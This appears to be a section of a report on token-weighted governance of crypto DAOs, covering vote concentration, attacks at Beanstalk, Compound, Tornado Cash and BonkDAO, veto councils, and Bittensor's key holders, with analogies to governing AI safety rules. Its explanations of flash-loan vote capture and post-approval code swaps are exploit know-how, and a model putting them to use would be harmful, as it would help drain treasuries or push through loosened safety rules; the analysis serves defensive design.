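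### Intermediaries and elected councils

Requiring holders to lock their tokens before voting can also concentrate power. At the currency exchange Curve, locking tokens for four years gives a holder the most votes and the largest share of the platform's profits per token. Many people want the profits without the wait, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary. The intermediary locks the tokens, keeps a fee and all the votes, and gives the customer a substitute token that pays the profits and is easy to sell.

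One intermediary, Convex, holds 53% of the voting power at Curve and 46% at Frax. Two others, StakeDAO and Aura, hold 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer, respectively. This arrangement concentrates power more thoroughly than delegation does, because customers cannot withdraw their votes and can only sell the substitute token, often at a large discount. Locking does seem to deter hostile buyers, since the researchers found no DAO with locking that had suffered an attack with newly bought tokens. But the protection is incomplete, as Dotan and colleagues describe a user who gathered 35% of the locked votes at Balancer and directed the platform's rewards to their own pool.

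Two DAOs in the sample, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, each elect a council of seven members who serve for six months. A council member has one vote regardless of the winning margin, whereas a delegate's power grows with every additional token. Holders cannot recall a member before the term ends, but members do not keep their seats merely because voters have forgotten about them.

Holders can also divide their votes among several candidates, which protects minorities. In an election for seven seats, a group with just over one eighth of the votes can secure a seat by giving them all to one candidate, because opponents who split the remaining votes among seven others could give each of them only slightly less than one eighth. But a group with just over half the votes can secure four seats and control every decision for six months. Both DAOs hold their elections off the blockchain, so a new council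 depends on the old one to hand over control of the shared wallet.

### World Liberty Financial

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company linked to the family of US President Donald Trump. Holders of its token, WLFI, voted on three major proposals in the first months of 2026. None concerned AI, but the votes show how much an organisation can control a vote it presents as a community decision.

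The first proposal was to spend up to 5% of the company's unlocked treasury on promoting its stablecoin USD1, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Early results showed about 67% against, according to Yellow's *World Liberty Financial Faces Backlash Over USD1 Treasury Vote*. By the deadline on 4 January, 77.75% were in favour. Unless early voters changed sides, the later votes must have outnumbered the early ones by at least two to one. Bitcoinist reported that nine wallets controlled nearly 60% of the voting power, enough to pass the proposal against everyone else. About 80% of investors' tokens were still locked, and critics complained that their holders had no say.

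In March, World Liberty Financial's token holders approved a scheme that gave those who locked up the most tokens access to the company's team. After Reuters reported on the offer, a spokesman described it as preferential access to business development staff and executives, with no guarantee of a partnership. Five wallets supplied two thirds of the voting power (The Defiant's *World Liberty Financial Passes Proposal Offering Team Access for Top Stakers*). Most comments on the company's forum supported the scheme, so the large wallets may not have acted against the wishes of most holders, but the largest holders stood to gain from it.

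The third ballot set the terms on which early investors could sell their 17 billion tokens. The tokens would stay locked for two more years and then become available gradually over another two. Voting was to last seven days, and the proposal needed a simple majority and a quorum of one billion tokens (Value The Markets' *World Liberty Financial Introduces Significant Governance Proposal for WLFI Tokens*). Supporters cast 1.5 billion votes within 15 minutes. A count published before the 6 May deadline showed 6.6 billion tokens in favour and 3.3 million, or 0.05%, against (Protos' *WLFI token falls 18% as governance vote branded a ‘scam’*). Four wallets cast 2.5 billion of the votes in favour.

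Investors who wanted better terms had little reason to vote against the company's offer. Protos reported that the tokens of anyone who voted no would stay locked indefinitely. Value The Markets' *World Liberty Financial Faces Scrutiny Over WLFI Token Sales and Governance Practices* says instead that this would happen to anyone who declined the new terms. Under that version, an investor could vote no and still accept the terms if they passed. In both accounts, the alternative to the offer was being unable to sell at all, so votes for it do not show that investors liked it.

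Justin Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and early backer, opposed the proposal but could not vote against it because the company had frozen his tokens. He is suing the company. Founders who chose the new schedule had to destroy 10% of their tokens.

Because addresses are pseudonymous, the concentration alone does not prove that insiders cast the deciding votes. The company's control over the procedure is easier to see, since it wrote the proposals, decided which tokens investors could sell and prevented a prominent opponent from voting. An AI developer that issued its own governance token could use the same powers to win a vote on relaxing a safety rule, then cite the result as public approval.

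### Is concentration always harmful?

The usual defence of large holders is that they have a reason to study proposals and lose money when decisions are bad. The results from MakerDAO partly support this, since delegates with more of their own money in the token served holders better. But *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, which used votes at major DAOs from 2020 and 2024, found that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth. The harm was smaller when platforms were larger, when tokens were hard to sell, and when holders had long-term incentives.

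Both results concern what is good for a platform and its investors. They are weak evidence about decisions that harm outsiders, such as the victims of a crime that an AI system without adequate limits helped someone commit.

### Cardano's three chambers

The blockchain Cardano requires different bodies to approve a change separately. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes the system, which began in September 2024. Talmon is affiliated with IOG, one of Cardano's three founding organisations, but the paper discusses the system's weaknesses openly.

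On the Cardano blockchain, holders of the token, ADA, give their votes to delegates or register as delegates themselves. Block producers, who run the computers that add transactions to the blockchain, form a second chamber. Their voting power depends on the amount of ADA that holders have assigned to them for that work. The third body, a constitutional committee, checks whether proposals comply with Cardano's constitution, a document about running the blockchain. The interim committee had seven members with one vote each, and five had to agree.

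| Change | Delegates | Block producers | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution | 67% | 51% | more than 67% |
| Major software upgrade | 60% | 51% | more than 67% |
| Network settings | 67% | 51% | more than 67% |
| Payment from the treasury | 67% | no vote | more than 67% |
| Removing the committee | 67% | 51% | no vote |

The figures for a new constitution are uncertain. Talmon and Elem give the thresholds above in their specification, but in their history of the constitution that took effect in February 2025, they report 75% for delegates. They also mention the committee's unanimous approval there, but no vote by block producers. A major software upgrade is a clearer example of a change that needs approval from delegates, the committee and block producers.

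An upgrade also takes effect only if enough block producers install the new software. The September 2024 upgrade required 70% of them to be ready, and the next one, in January 2025, required 85%, both weighted by ADA. If too few install it, the blockchain continues on the old version. Many separate operators therefore have to carry out the decision, whereas a vote on a model's training text would depend on a single developer to implement it.

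Cardano has no quorum based on the total supply. Percentages in delegate votes are calculated from active votes, meaning the ADA behind delegates who have voted in roughly the last 100 days. Abstentions drop out of the calculation, but an active delegate who stays silent counts as voting no. If a delegate stops voting, the ADA behind that delegate no longer counts until the delegate becomes active again. This partly addresses idle delegations, but it doesn't help when the delegate still votes and only the holder has lost interest. Talmon and Elem acknowledge that holders may not monitor their delegates if doing so takes too much effort.

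In March 2026, delegates held about 5.8 billion ADA, or 15.7% of the circulating supply. A 67% majority could therefore represent as little as 10.5% of circulating ADA. The 10 largest delegates had 48.7% of the active votes, and the 20 largest had 63.6%.

The ten largest delegates hold 48.7% of the active votes, so with a simple majority they would need only a little help to pass any proposal that needed only delegates' votes. Under the 67% rule, even the 20 largest would fail if all the others voted no or stayed silent. Blocking a proposal is much easier. The seven largest delegates must together hold at least seven-tenths of that 48.7%, or about 34% of the active votes, which is enough to stop a 67% majority.

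The chambers are less independent than they appear. ADA holders choose both the delegates and the block producers, so a wealthy holder could use the same tokens to gain influence in both chambers. About 20 groups of block producers controlled 51% of the ADA assigned for block production in 2025. Nobody can buy extra votes on the committee, but delegates and block producers elect its members and can remove them all. Someone who controlled both chambers could eventually replace the committee, although this would take time and attract attention.

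### The vote that failed at 65.2%

In 2026 a Cardano proposal about a conference won 65.2% approval but failed because it needed 66.67%. It would have passed easily under the simple majority that World Liberty Financial used, so the higher threshold can look like a defence against capture.

The shortfall was small compared with the voting power of individual delegates. If the active votes were about the same as in March and nobody abstained, 1.47 percentage points come to about 85 million ADA. The ten largest delegates averaged 280 million each, so one of them could have reversed the result by changing sides. Some of the 34.8% not in favour may have come from delegates who never voted, because the rule counts not voting as opposition.

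The result shows that the threshold was high enough to stop a large majority. It would be evidence of resistance to capture only if the supporters were pursuing a private interest at other holders' expense, which the percentages cannot establish. The same rule would have stopped a sensible proposal with the same support. A stronger test of the separate chambers would be a case where a few rich delegates pushed a proposal past 67% and the committee or the block producers then rejected it.

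A high threshold still makes it harder to capture a vote and change a rule. Nine wallets with nearly 60% of the votes could not have passed a proposal by themselves if it had needed two thirds. But a high threshold also protects whatever rule is already in force. Under a two-thirds requirement, anyone with 35% of the votes could block a change, whether that was a group worried about AI risks stopping a developer from loosening a safety limit or a developer stopping everyone else from tightening one.

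## Three attacks on token votes, and what delays and vetoes did

On 17 April 2022, an attacker held more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, an Ethereum platform that issued a stablecoin, for a single transaction. This was enough to meet Beanstalk's two-thirds threshold, and the platform lost about $182 million. That attack and the later ones on Compound and Tornado Cash concerned money rather than AI, but each exploited a different weakness in procedures that a DAO could also use to vote on an AI safety rule.

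### Beanstalk: votes borrowed for one transaction

Beanstalk's users gained votes by depositing tokens in a common pool called the Silo. Under an emergency rule, anyone could execute a proposal immediately if it was at least a day old and two thirds of the voting weight supported it.

The attacker submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine but contained code to transfer Beanstalk's assets. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, 24 hours later the attacker took out flash loans of more than $1 billion, exchanged them for tokens that the Silo accepted and deposited those tokens. This gave the attacker about 79% of the votes. In the same transaction, they triggered the emergency rule, emptied the platform and repaid the loans. Feichtinger and colleagues put the profit at around $76 million. Dotan and colleagues give more than $180 million, which looks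 like the platform's total loss rather than the attacker's profit.

The emergency function measured support by the deposits in the Silo at the moment of execution. Beanstalk's project leads later admitted that they had not used a "flash loan resistant measure" of the vote, The Paypers reported. Counting deposits as of the day the attacker submitted the proposal would have stopped the attack, because the borrowed tokens would have carried no votes.

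A mandatory delay after the vote would have stopped the Beanstalk theft only if combined with another measure, such as a recount. Beanstalk did impose a wait, but it came before the decisive votes, so nobody had time to react to them. If the contract had waited a day after approval and counted again before execution, the borrowed votes would have been gone. Without a recount, the theft would have gone ahead a day late, although depositors could have used the day to withdraw their money.

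Raising the threshold would have required a larger loan without making the attack much harder. Someone who starts with no votes needs *t*/(1 − *t*) times everyone else's voting weight to reach a share *t*. That is twice the others' weight for two thirds, and about 3.8 times for the 79% this attacker reached. A 90% threshold would have required nine times, or about 2.4 times what this attacker borrowed. Flash loans need no collateral, so the main limit was how much money the lending platforms had available. Legitimate proposals would also have had great trouble reaching 90%.

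A veto holder could have intervened only during the day before the vote, because the vote and the theft took place in one transaction. The proposal had little support that day and appeared to be a donation, so someone would have had to read the code to recognize the attack.

### Compound: votes that arrived in the last half hour

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys asked the lending platform Compound to invest 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, in a product the group had created. The group's leader, known as Humpy, had earlier gathered 35% of the locked votes at Balancer. A first version of the proposal that month received 578,660 votes against and 118,530 in favour, far below the 400,000 needed for a quorum, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). Nine days after submitting it, the group tried again with Proposal 289.

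Proposal 289 passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reported that only 57 addresses voted. Pahari and colleagues traced the winning votes to 29 addresses that had acquired tokens over the previous four months. Humpy's group got about 564,000 tokens through centralised exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. The plan's opponents at Compound had estimated on the forum that the group held around 325,000.

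The group also hid its strength until the end. The proposal received 563,591 of its votes in favour in the last 34 minutes. Before that it had about 118,600, almost exactly the total of the failed attempt, so anyone who checked the count that morning would have expected another defeat.

Pahari and colleagues blame voter apathy as well as late voting, arguing that opponents had grown used to winning and that fewer voted against each successive proposal. But the published tallies for the July votes show that votes against rose from 578,660 to 633,636. Opponents still lost by fewer than 50,000 votes, apparently because they did not know how many they needed.

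Whether this was an attack is disputed. Lewellen, a risk specialist for Compound, said it could count as one if the group kept trying to take funds against the will of all the other delegates. Humpy replied that talk of stealing was wrong and misleading, because the contract limited what the group could do with the money (The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*). The critics answered that the Golden Boys' own key holders would control the wallet. On either account, the group broke no procedural rules.

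Recording balances earlier would have made little difference, because the group had been buying for four months. With a quorum of 700,000, the proposal would have fallen about 18,000 votes short, but the group could have bought or borrowed those votes if it had known. A two-thirds approval threshold would have been much harder to meet. With 633,636 votes against, the group would have needed 1,267,272 in favour, nearly twice what it had.

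The easiest remedy was to stop late votes from deciding the result. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Proposal 289 passed its quorum of 400,000 votes only in the final half hour. Lido allows only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think that either rule would probably have defeated Proposal 289. Its opponents at Compound would still have needed about 50,000 more votes from tokens that holders had delegated before voting began.

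Compound did have a mandatory delay of two days, and the dispute ended during it. On 28 July someone submitted Proposal 290, which would give a group of key holders the power to cancel approved proposals. It could hardly have passed in time, since Proposal 289 had taken four days. But by 30 July Humpy and Compound had reached a truce, and the transfer never happened (The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote*). The delay gave the two sides time to negotiate, but that protection depends on the winner being willing to talk. At Balancer, Humpy had made peace in exchange for control of 17.5% of the platform's future token rewards. Compound's voters later appointed a veto holder.

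### Tornado Cash: approval for code that changed

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide who sent them, and holders of its TORN token vote on upgrades. In May 2023 an attacker bought TORN and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the voters had accepted before. Voters approved it on 20 May, but it had an extra function that let the attacker destroy the proposal's code and put different code in its place. The replacement code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the DAO (The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*).

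This was possible because the voters had approved an address rather than the code itself. A proposal on Ethereum uses an address to identify the contract that the governance contract will call. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) explains that an Ethereum instruction called CREATE2 lets a developer change the code while keeping the address. The study found that more than 99% of the addresses in the proposals it examined pointed to published code. Publication lets voters read the code as it stands when they vote, but it doesn't stop the developer from replacing it afterwards.

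Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker took more than $1 million and had sold about 470,000 TORN by the end of the week. The attacker then proposed giving up the fake votes, and the proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. The other holders could not have outvoted 1.2 million fake votes, so Tornado Cash recovered its voting system only because the attacker chose to return it.

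Neither a higher quorum nor an earlier record of balances addresses this kind of attack, because the voters supported the proposal willingly and the fake votes did not exist until it had taken effect. A longer delay could have helped the attacker, who needed time between approval and execution to swap the code. A veto holder could have cancelled the proposal, but only after noticing either the self-destruct function, which the voters had missed, or the code swap. The more reliable defence is a contract that stores a fingerprint of the code when voting starts and executes only code that matches it.

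The same weakness can arise in ordinary documents. If the public votes for a safety policy under which a model must refuse "the uses listed in the annex", and the developer can edit the annex, the developer can change the policy after voters have approved it. Voters can also lose control of their ballots. For almost four months in 2021, an error at Tally, a popular voting website, recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour, and Feichtinger and colleagues note that a voter who noticed could not take the vote back.

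In 2026 researchers warned of another malicious proposal at Tornado Cash. It was presented as a way to set new fees, but according to the security researcher Pascal Caversaccio, it would have replaced the DAO's main address, which held $23 million in TORN, with an attacker's address that began with the same 15 characters. Researchers at the monitoring organisation L2BEAT were suspicious because the proposal pointed to unpublished code, which is very unusual for Tornado Cash proposals (Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*).

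### Twenty-eight incidents

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents at DAOs from papers, audits, news reports and conversations with experts. In 14 of them someone used a large holding of tokens. Nine involved misleading or wearing down voters, nine involved exploiting faults in code, and four involved bribery. The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined methods.

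Pahari and colleagues asked whether a different voting procedure would have prevented each of the same 28 cases. They concluded that it would have prevented 16, which they call governance attacks. They attributed the other 12 to faults in the financial platform, carelessness by the DAO, or bribery, which they think no procedure can rule out. Their examples of carelessness include failing to spot a disguised proposal, so Tornado Cash seems to fall outside the 16, although a check on the code would have stopped it.

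Six of the 16 governance attacks exploited bugs in the voting contract. In the other ten, the attacker acquired tokens, and five of those attempts failed. Pahari and colleagues report that in all five failed attempts, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. At Venus, a lending platform, the veto holder cancelled a proposal to take over the treasury after it had won a majority of the votes. Yuan Finance also had a veto holder, who did nothing, and the attack succeeded.

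These figures favour vetoes, but they come from a handful of cases. An attack that a veto holder quietly stopped may never have reached the news, and some attackers probably avoid DAOs with a veto, so the count could understate how much vetoes help. It may also overstate their effect, because an attack can fail for other reasons even where somebody could have vetoed it. Indexed Finance, a case described by Feichtinger and colleagues, survived two attempts in November 2023 without using a veto.

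The first attacker at Indexed Finance bought tokens over ten hours, voted and then sold them, but the other holders narrowly won the vote. Six days later, a second attacker arrived with more tokens than the holders could match. The holders had already opened a vote on locking the treasury away permanently, and the attacker had bought too late to be included in the record of balances used for that vote. This let the holders threaten to leave the attacker with nothing, although they would have lost the treasury too. The attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000, and the holders then handed control to a group of former contributors.

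In 15 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, nobody has the authority to stop a malicious proposal. Seven of these, including Uniswap, also let newly bought tokens vote and have no protection against votes cast in the last minutes of voting.

### The ENS Security Council

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) DAO gave a council a veto before anyone had attacked the DAO. Its treasury was growing while the share of tokens that holders had delegated was falling. At one point in December 2023, an attacker could have made up to three times the cost of buying control, according to the proposal that founded the council (alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*). As a stopgap, ENS had assigned 3.8 million tokens to a contract that could only vote against proposals.

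The Security Council began work in July 2024 with eight members. Any four could cancel an approved proposal during the two-day delay before it took effect. The council could not make or amend proposals, or spend money. In the ENS contracts, the standard role that can cancel proposals can also queue new actions, so ENS gave that role to a separate contract that can only cancel, and let the council control that contract. After two years, anyone could call a function to remove the council's power to cancel.

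The number of signatures required for a veto determines which failure is more likely. If the threshold is four out of eight, someone who bribes or hacks four members can cancel any proposal, while an attack gets past the council if five members are asleep, unreachable or unwilling. Raising the threshold to five means that five members must be bribed or hacked, but four absences then disable the veto. Stealing enough keys is a realistic danger. Dotan and colleagues cite the theft from the Ronin bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, in which attackers obtained five of the nine keys.

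The main objection to such a council is that it moves the risk of capture from the voters to the people who can overrule them. Its founding proposal conceded that a compromised council could block everything the voters approved, including its own removal, until its term ended. Such a council could not loosen an AI safety rule by itself, but it could stop everyone else from tightening one, as a large minority can under a two-thirds rule.

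In June 2026 an executive of ENS Labs, the company that develops the service, proposed moving most of the treasury to a foundation board on which the company would have two of the five seats. Nick Johnson, a co-founder of ENS, delegated the votes of his own tokens to himself to support the plan, after which he held about half of all delegated votes. Brantly Millegan, a member of the council, called the plan "treasury capture" and said he would prepare a veto (The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*).

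Each side could therefore accuse the other of capture. If Johnson's tokens passed the plan over the objections of most other delegates, a council veto might protect the DAO from its largest voter. But the vote would have followed the rules, and Johnson had owned a large stake from the start, so a veto could also look like a few office-holders overruling a budget decision they disliked.

The council's two-year term was about to end, and its renewal came up for a vote at the same time. A non-binding poll approved the renewal, but the binding vote rejected it by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million, according to Tally (2026). Johnson, who controlled an estimated 3.26 million tokens, voted against. Without his tokens, the votes against would have fallen to about 0.6 million, and the renewal would have passed with roughly 66%. He said he supported having a council but not that list of members.

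The time limit was meant to protect voters from a captured council. But it also let someone with half the votes decline to renew the council instead of having to corrupt it. Without a replacement, the veto would have lapsed on 24 July 2026 while the threat that justified it remained.

The voters elected a replacement in July. Its term runs to July 2028, and it can cancel a proposal if five of its eight members agree. ENS (2026) lists the emergencies in which the body may act, such as a proposal that passed with votes bought through a flash loan, and excludes ordinary disagreements over budgets or organisation. Members sign a legal agreement, undergo identity checks and can lose their seats for knowingly exceeding their powers.

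Johnson is one of the eight council members, and so is Alex Netto, a prominent critic of the treasury plan. Johnson also submitted the proposal that gave the council its power. He needs four other members to cancel anything. But the council's independence from him is still doubtful, because he is the largest voter. Any five members who overruled him would later need his support, or much higher turnout from everyone else, to keep the veto.

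### What a delay can and cannot do

A mandatory delay helps only if people can use it to object, cancel the change or leave. Objecting is usually too slow to work by itself. At Uniswap, a proposal would take effect after two days, but a vote to repeal it would take at least eleven. Objectors therefore need a veto holder who will listen, or an opponent who will negotiate, as Humpy did.

A delay also helps only if somebody is watching. In 2023 an attacker tested whether anyone was watching Synthetify, a nearly abandoned platform, by submitting more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed unopposed after a seven-day vote, and another week's delay would probably not have stopped it.

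By contrast, the exchange Binance says its monitoring system caught a suspicious proposal in August 2026, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. The proposal threatened a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million, and Binance helped the DAO stop it (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). This is the company's own account of its success, but it shows that someone other than a voter can notice a suspicious proposal.

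When a delay comes matters as much as how long it lasts. BonkDAO, which managed the treasury of the joke cryptocurrency BONK, lost about $20 million in July 2026. The proposal that took the money had been open to inspection since 30 June, and one of its two listed actions was to send 4.4 trillion BONK to an outside address. An attacker bought 882.1 billion tokens in the last two days, just above the quorum of 879.95 billion, and voted on the final day. Voting closed on 6 July, and the treasury emptied in the same block, the smallest unit of time on a blockchain (Rekt's *BonkDAO*).

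The seven days before the BonkDAO theft were a voting period, with no wait after approval. BTC-ECHO's *Angreifer raubt BonkDAO mit einem einzigen Vote aus* calls them a timelock and argues that this intended protection gave the attacker time to prepare. The attacker could use the week because tokens bought on the sixth day still counted. If the contract had recorded balances on 30 June, anyone planning the theft would have had to buy the tokens before announcing it.

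The project's first public statement came just over eight hours after voting closed. A two-day delay would have left plenty of time to respond, if someone had the power to cancel. A higher quorum would also have helped. The treasury held about five times as many tokens as the attacker needed, so with a quorum five times higher, the votes would have cost about as much as the theft brought in, although the attacker could have resold the tokens afterwards. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* quotes an adviser to another cryptocurrency project who asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?"

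A delay may have failed to protect Hifi Finance, a lending platform, because nobody could cancel proposals during it. In March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues recorded that Hifi had a two-day delay but no guardian with the power to cancel, and that three addresses each held more tokens than the total holders had delegated. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an attacker won control of the DAO with last-minute votes, and about $1 million in collateral was moved out. Hifi may have changed its settings between March 2024 and the attack, so this evidence is only suggestive.

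Feichtinger and colleagues warn that a longer process makes attacks less attractive but also slows every decision, which can itself be dangerous. For example, if researchers discovered that an AI agent could be tricked into emptying its users' accounts, a DAO with Uniswap's timetable would need eleven days to lower the agent's spending cap.

This is the case for making AI safety rules quick to tighten and slow to loosen. A small group could lower the cap from $10,000 a day to $1,000 at once, while raising it again would take a full vote and a delay. ENS has used a version of this, in which its first Security Council could immediately switch off a compromised contract for registering names but could not replace it. Beanstalk's emergency rule shows why the fast route has to be limited to tightening. The rule applied to every kind of proposal, including one to give away the assets. If it had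 only allowed voters to freeze the platform, the attacker could have disrupted the platform but not taken the money.

Letting a small group tighten limits quickly can still do harm. A competitor who controlled the group could cripple a useful system by setting its limits near zero, and the owners would have to wait for a full vote to restore the old limits. One remedy is to let emergency restrictions expire after a few weeks unless the voters confirm them, but an attacker who knows the expiry date can wait until they lapse.

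When a rule is a number, such as a $10,000 cap, software can check whether a change tightens or loosens it and apply the right delay. An amendment to an AI constitution is harder to classify. An instruction to refuse more questions about medicines might prevent some poisonings but also leave a patient without a warning about a dangerous drug combination. People would have to decide whether such a change counts as tightening, and anyone who wanted to avoid the delay would try to influence that decision.

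## Bittensor and other AI projects governed by tokens

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, for AI work. Its promoters present it as an alternative to AI controlled by a few companies, so investors care who controls Bittensor. Its rules mostly concern software and payments rather than what a model may do. But they also decide which AI projects receive money and who runs them, which makes them closer to AI safety rules than most treasury votes are.

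Bittensor Commons (2026), a non-profit that promotes the network, counts more than 100 teams running subnets. A subnet is a section of the network with an owner, a task such as training a language model, and its own token, called alpha. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. The blockchain keeps creating new TAO and divides it among the subnets. Holders can steer some of this money by staking TAO in a subnet, which means depositing it in the subnet's pool.

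Allen and colleagues describe Bittensor as using token-weighted voting, which fairly describes how stakes direct payments. But according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, staking gives no vote on changes to the network's software.

### The Triumvirate and the Senate

A single private key, known as sudo, could once change anything on Bittensor. Bittensor's documentation from December 2024 describes the procedure meant to replace it. Only the Triumvirate, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, could propose operations for the blockchain to perform. More than half of a body called the Senate had to approve the proposal, and a member of the Triumvirate then had to close it. The blockchain carried out the proposal in the same block that it was closed, and the documentation mentions no mandatory delay.

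Bittensor's senators had one vote each, but they needed tokens to get a seat. According to Bittensor's *Senate* (2025), a candidate had to have more than 2% of all staked tokens, including those delegated by other holders. Once all twelve seats were full, a newcomer with a larger stake could replace the senator with the smallest stake.

A full Senate needed seven approvals, so senators with just over 14% of staked tokens could approve a change. Empty seats didn't count, so a smaller Senate needed fewer approvals. In an example in the documentation, two approvals are enough in a three-member Senate, and those two senators could represent little more than 4% of staked tokens. The Senate was a check on the Triumvirate, but it could not make proposals or force the Triumvirate to close one that the Senate had approved.

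Bittensor has since removed the Senate from its software. By mid-2026, Bittensor's documentation stated that there was no voting on the blockchain and that the Triumvirate held the sudo key as a shared wallet. Blockworks reports that two of the wallet's three signatures are enough for an upgrade and that the foundation has not named the signers.

Unlike Cardano's block producers, the operators of Bittensor's blockchain cannot easily refuse an upgrade. Only approved computers may add blocks, and the Rao Foundation, which develops the software, runs those computers.

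### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI, one of the best-known developers on Bittensor, announced that it was leaving. It ran three subnets and had trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on the computers of more than 70 independent contributors. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" in a statement partly reproduced in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He claimed that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, effectively controlled the Triumvirate and changed the network at will. Steeves had stepped down as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive two months earlier.

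Dare alleged that Steeves had stopped TAO payments to Covenant's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its own community channels and withdrawn infrastructure it relied on. He also accused Steeves of timing large token sales to pressure the company.

Steeves's first public replies did not address these allegations. He wrote that the episode would lead to "headless" subnets and that Bittensor would invent a form of ownership based on locked tokens. He later called the departure a "deep betrayal" and accused Dare of trying to cause "maximum pain", according to Index.vn's *Bittensor co-founder criticizes Samuel Dare over TAO price collapse*. In these remarks he did not answer the charge about who controlled the upgrades.

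The price of TAO fell about 16%, from $338 to $285, within two hours of the announcement, and then recovered to $294. Index.vn puts the eventual fall at 25%. The infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz reports in *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* that Covenant also sold about 37,000 TAO for around $10.2 million. Going by the price and market value in the same article, that was about 0.4% of the TAO in circulation.

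Dare had accused Steeves of using token sales as a weapon, and Dare's own company sold a large holding as it left. The sale does not show that Dare meant to hurt other holders, because a company that had lost faith in the network would want to sell anyway. The price also does not show how much of the fall came from the sales and how much from the news.

### The record of 41 upgrades

On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published internal documents and an analysis of blockchain records. According to Unchained, the site claimed that someone using infrastructure Steeves controlled had proposed 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023, signed each one first and deployed it. It said the other two key holders had added their signatures within minutes, without public discussion.

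The blockchain records the times of the signatures, so they are easy to check. Linking an address to Steeves takes other evidence, and the site relied on whistleblowers for part of its case. The quick signatures may be innocent, since the three could have discussed each upgrade privately beforehand, and it is normal in a small software team for one person to prepare the releases. But if the site's figures are right, the other two signatures were not much of a public check.

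If Steeves stopped Covenant's payments, that should also have left a trace on the blockchain, but The Block and Unchained report it only as Dare's allegation. In May, Steeves presented a new operation that officially lets the protocol switch off payments to particular subnets (TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s New Inference Layer Landed this Week*), but this doesn't prove that he stopped Covenant's payments in April.

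Dare's broader accusation holds even without the disputed details. BlockEden.xyz wrote that since February no central entity had been able to override decisions on Bittensor, but Bittensor's documentation contradicts this. Two key holders can change the network without asking anyone who owns TAO. Nobody has proved that Steeves could always get a second signature.

### Taking over a subnet with locked tokens

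The first reform after the dispute concerned the ownership of subnets and left the Triumvirate's power intact. Within about a week, Steeves presented "conviction", a score that people earn by locking a subnet's tokens. They can credit the score to any account, so the system works like a continuous election to choose the subnet's owner, in which both tokens and time count.

People could lock tokens from May, but the score had no effect until an upgrade in July. Under the rule that Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, describes, a subnet becomes open to a takeover when it is more than a year old and the total conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens. Ownership then passes to the account with the highest score. If a challenger permanently locks *L* tokens, the conviction after *t* days is

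*L*(1 − e^(−*t*/43)).

This comes to 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Tokens locked in favour of the current owner count in full immediately.

Suppose a subnet has one million tokens and its owner has locked 100,000. A challenger who locks 150,000 will overtake the owner after about 47 days. In the meantime, the owner can see the challenge and respond by locking more tokens, which count immediately. Surprise purchases like the one at BonkDAO are therefore much less useful under this system.

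Bittensor changed the rule in August. According to its *Network upgrades, in order*, a single account now needs a score of 18%, a change meant to make takeovers at least as expensive as they were before another release that month. If all the tokens in the example are eligible, the challenger with 150,000 can no longer win, and one with 200,000 needs about 99 days to win.

The mechanism gives token holders real power over subnets, including those that train AI models. It could also let a wealthy buyer take over a subnet and try to remove the limits on a model trained there. But the key holders set the mechanism's terms by signing upgrades, and they raised the threshold within weeks without a token vote. The July release added a check that the key holders sign exactly the code that passed the tests. This check addresses the kind of code swap that defeated voters at Tornado Cash, but it gives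 nobody else a say in what the key holders sign.

### A review in which silence means consent

Bittensor also plans to put network-wide changes to a formal vote. Under its *Governance Plan* (2026), up to 20 appointed people will be able to submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members will have to approve a proposal within seven days. Up to 32 people will then review it. Sixteen seats are for large stakers and sixteen are for the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices, with new selections every 60 days.

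The review starts with a 24-hour delay, which grows as objections accumulate, up to two days. If 51% of reviewers object, they cancel the proposal. If 75% approve, it takes effect in the next block. Otherwise, it takes effect when the delay ends.

| | Described in 2024 | In use in mid-2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Triumvirate | Key holders | Up to 20 appointed proposers |
| Who approves | Majority of the Senate | Two of three key holders | Two of three Triumvirate members |
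| Who else can stop it | Triumvirate, by not closing it | Nobody | 51% of up to 32 reviewers |
| Delay | None stated | None stated | One to two days, or none with 75% approval |
| If the reviewing body ignores it | It fails | There is no such body | It takes effect |

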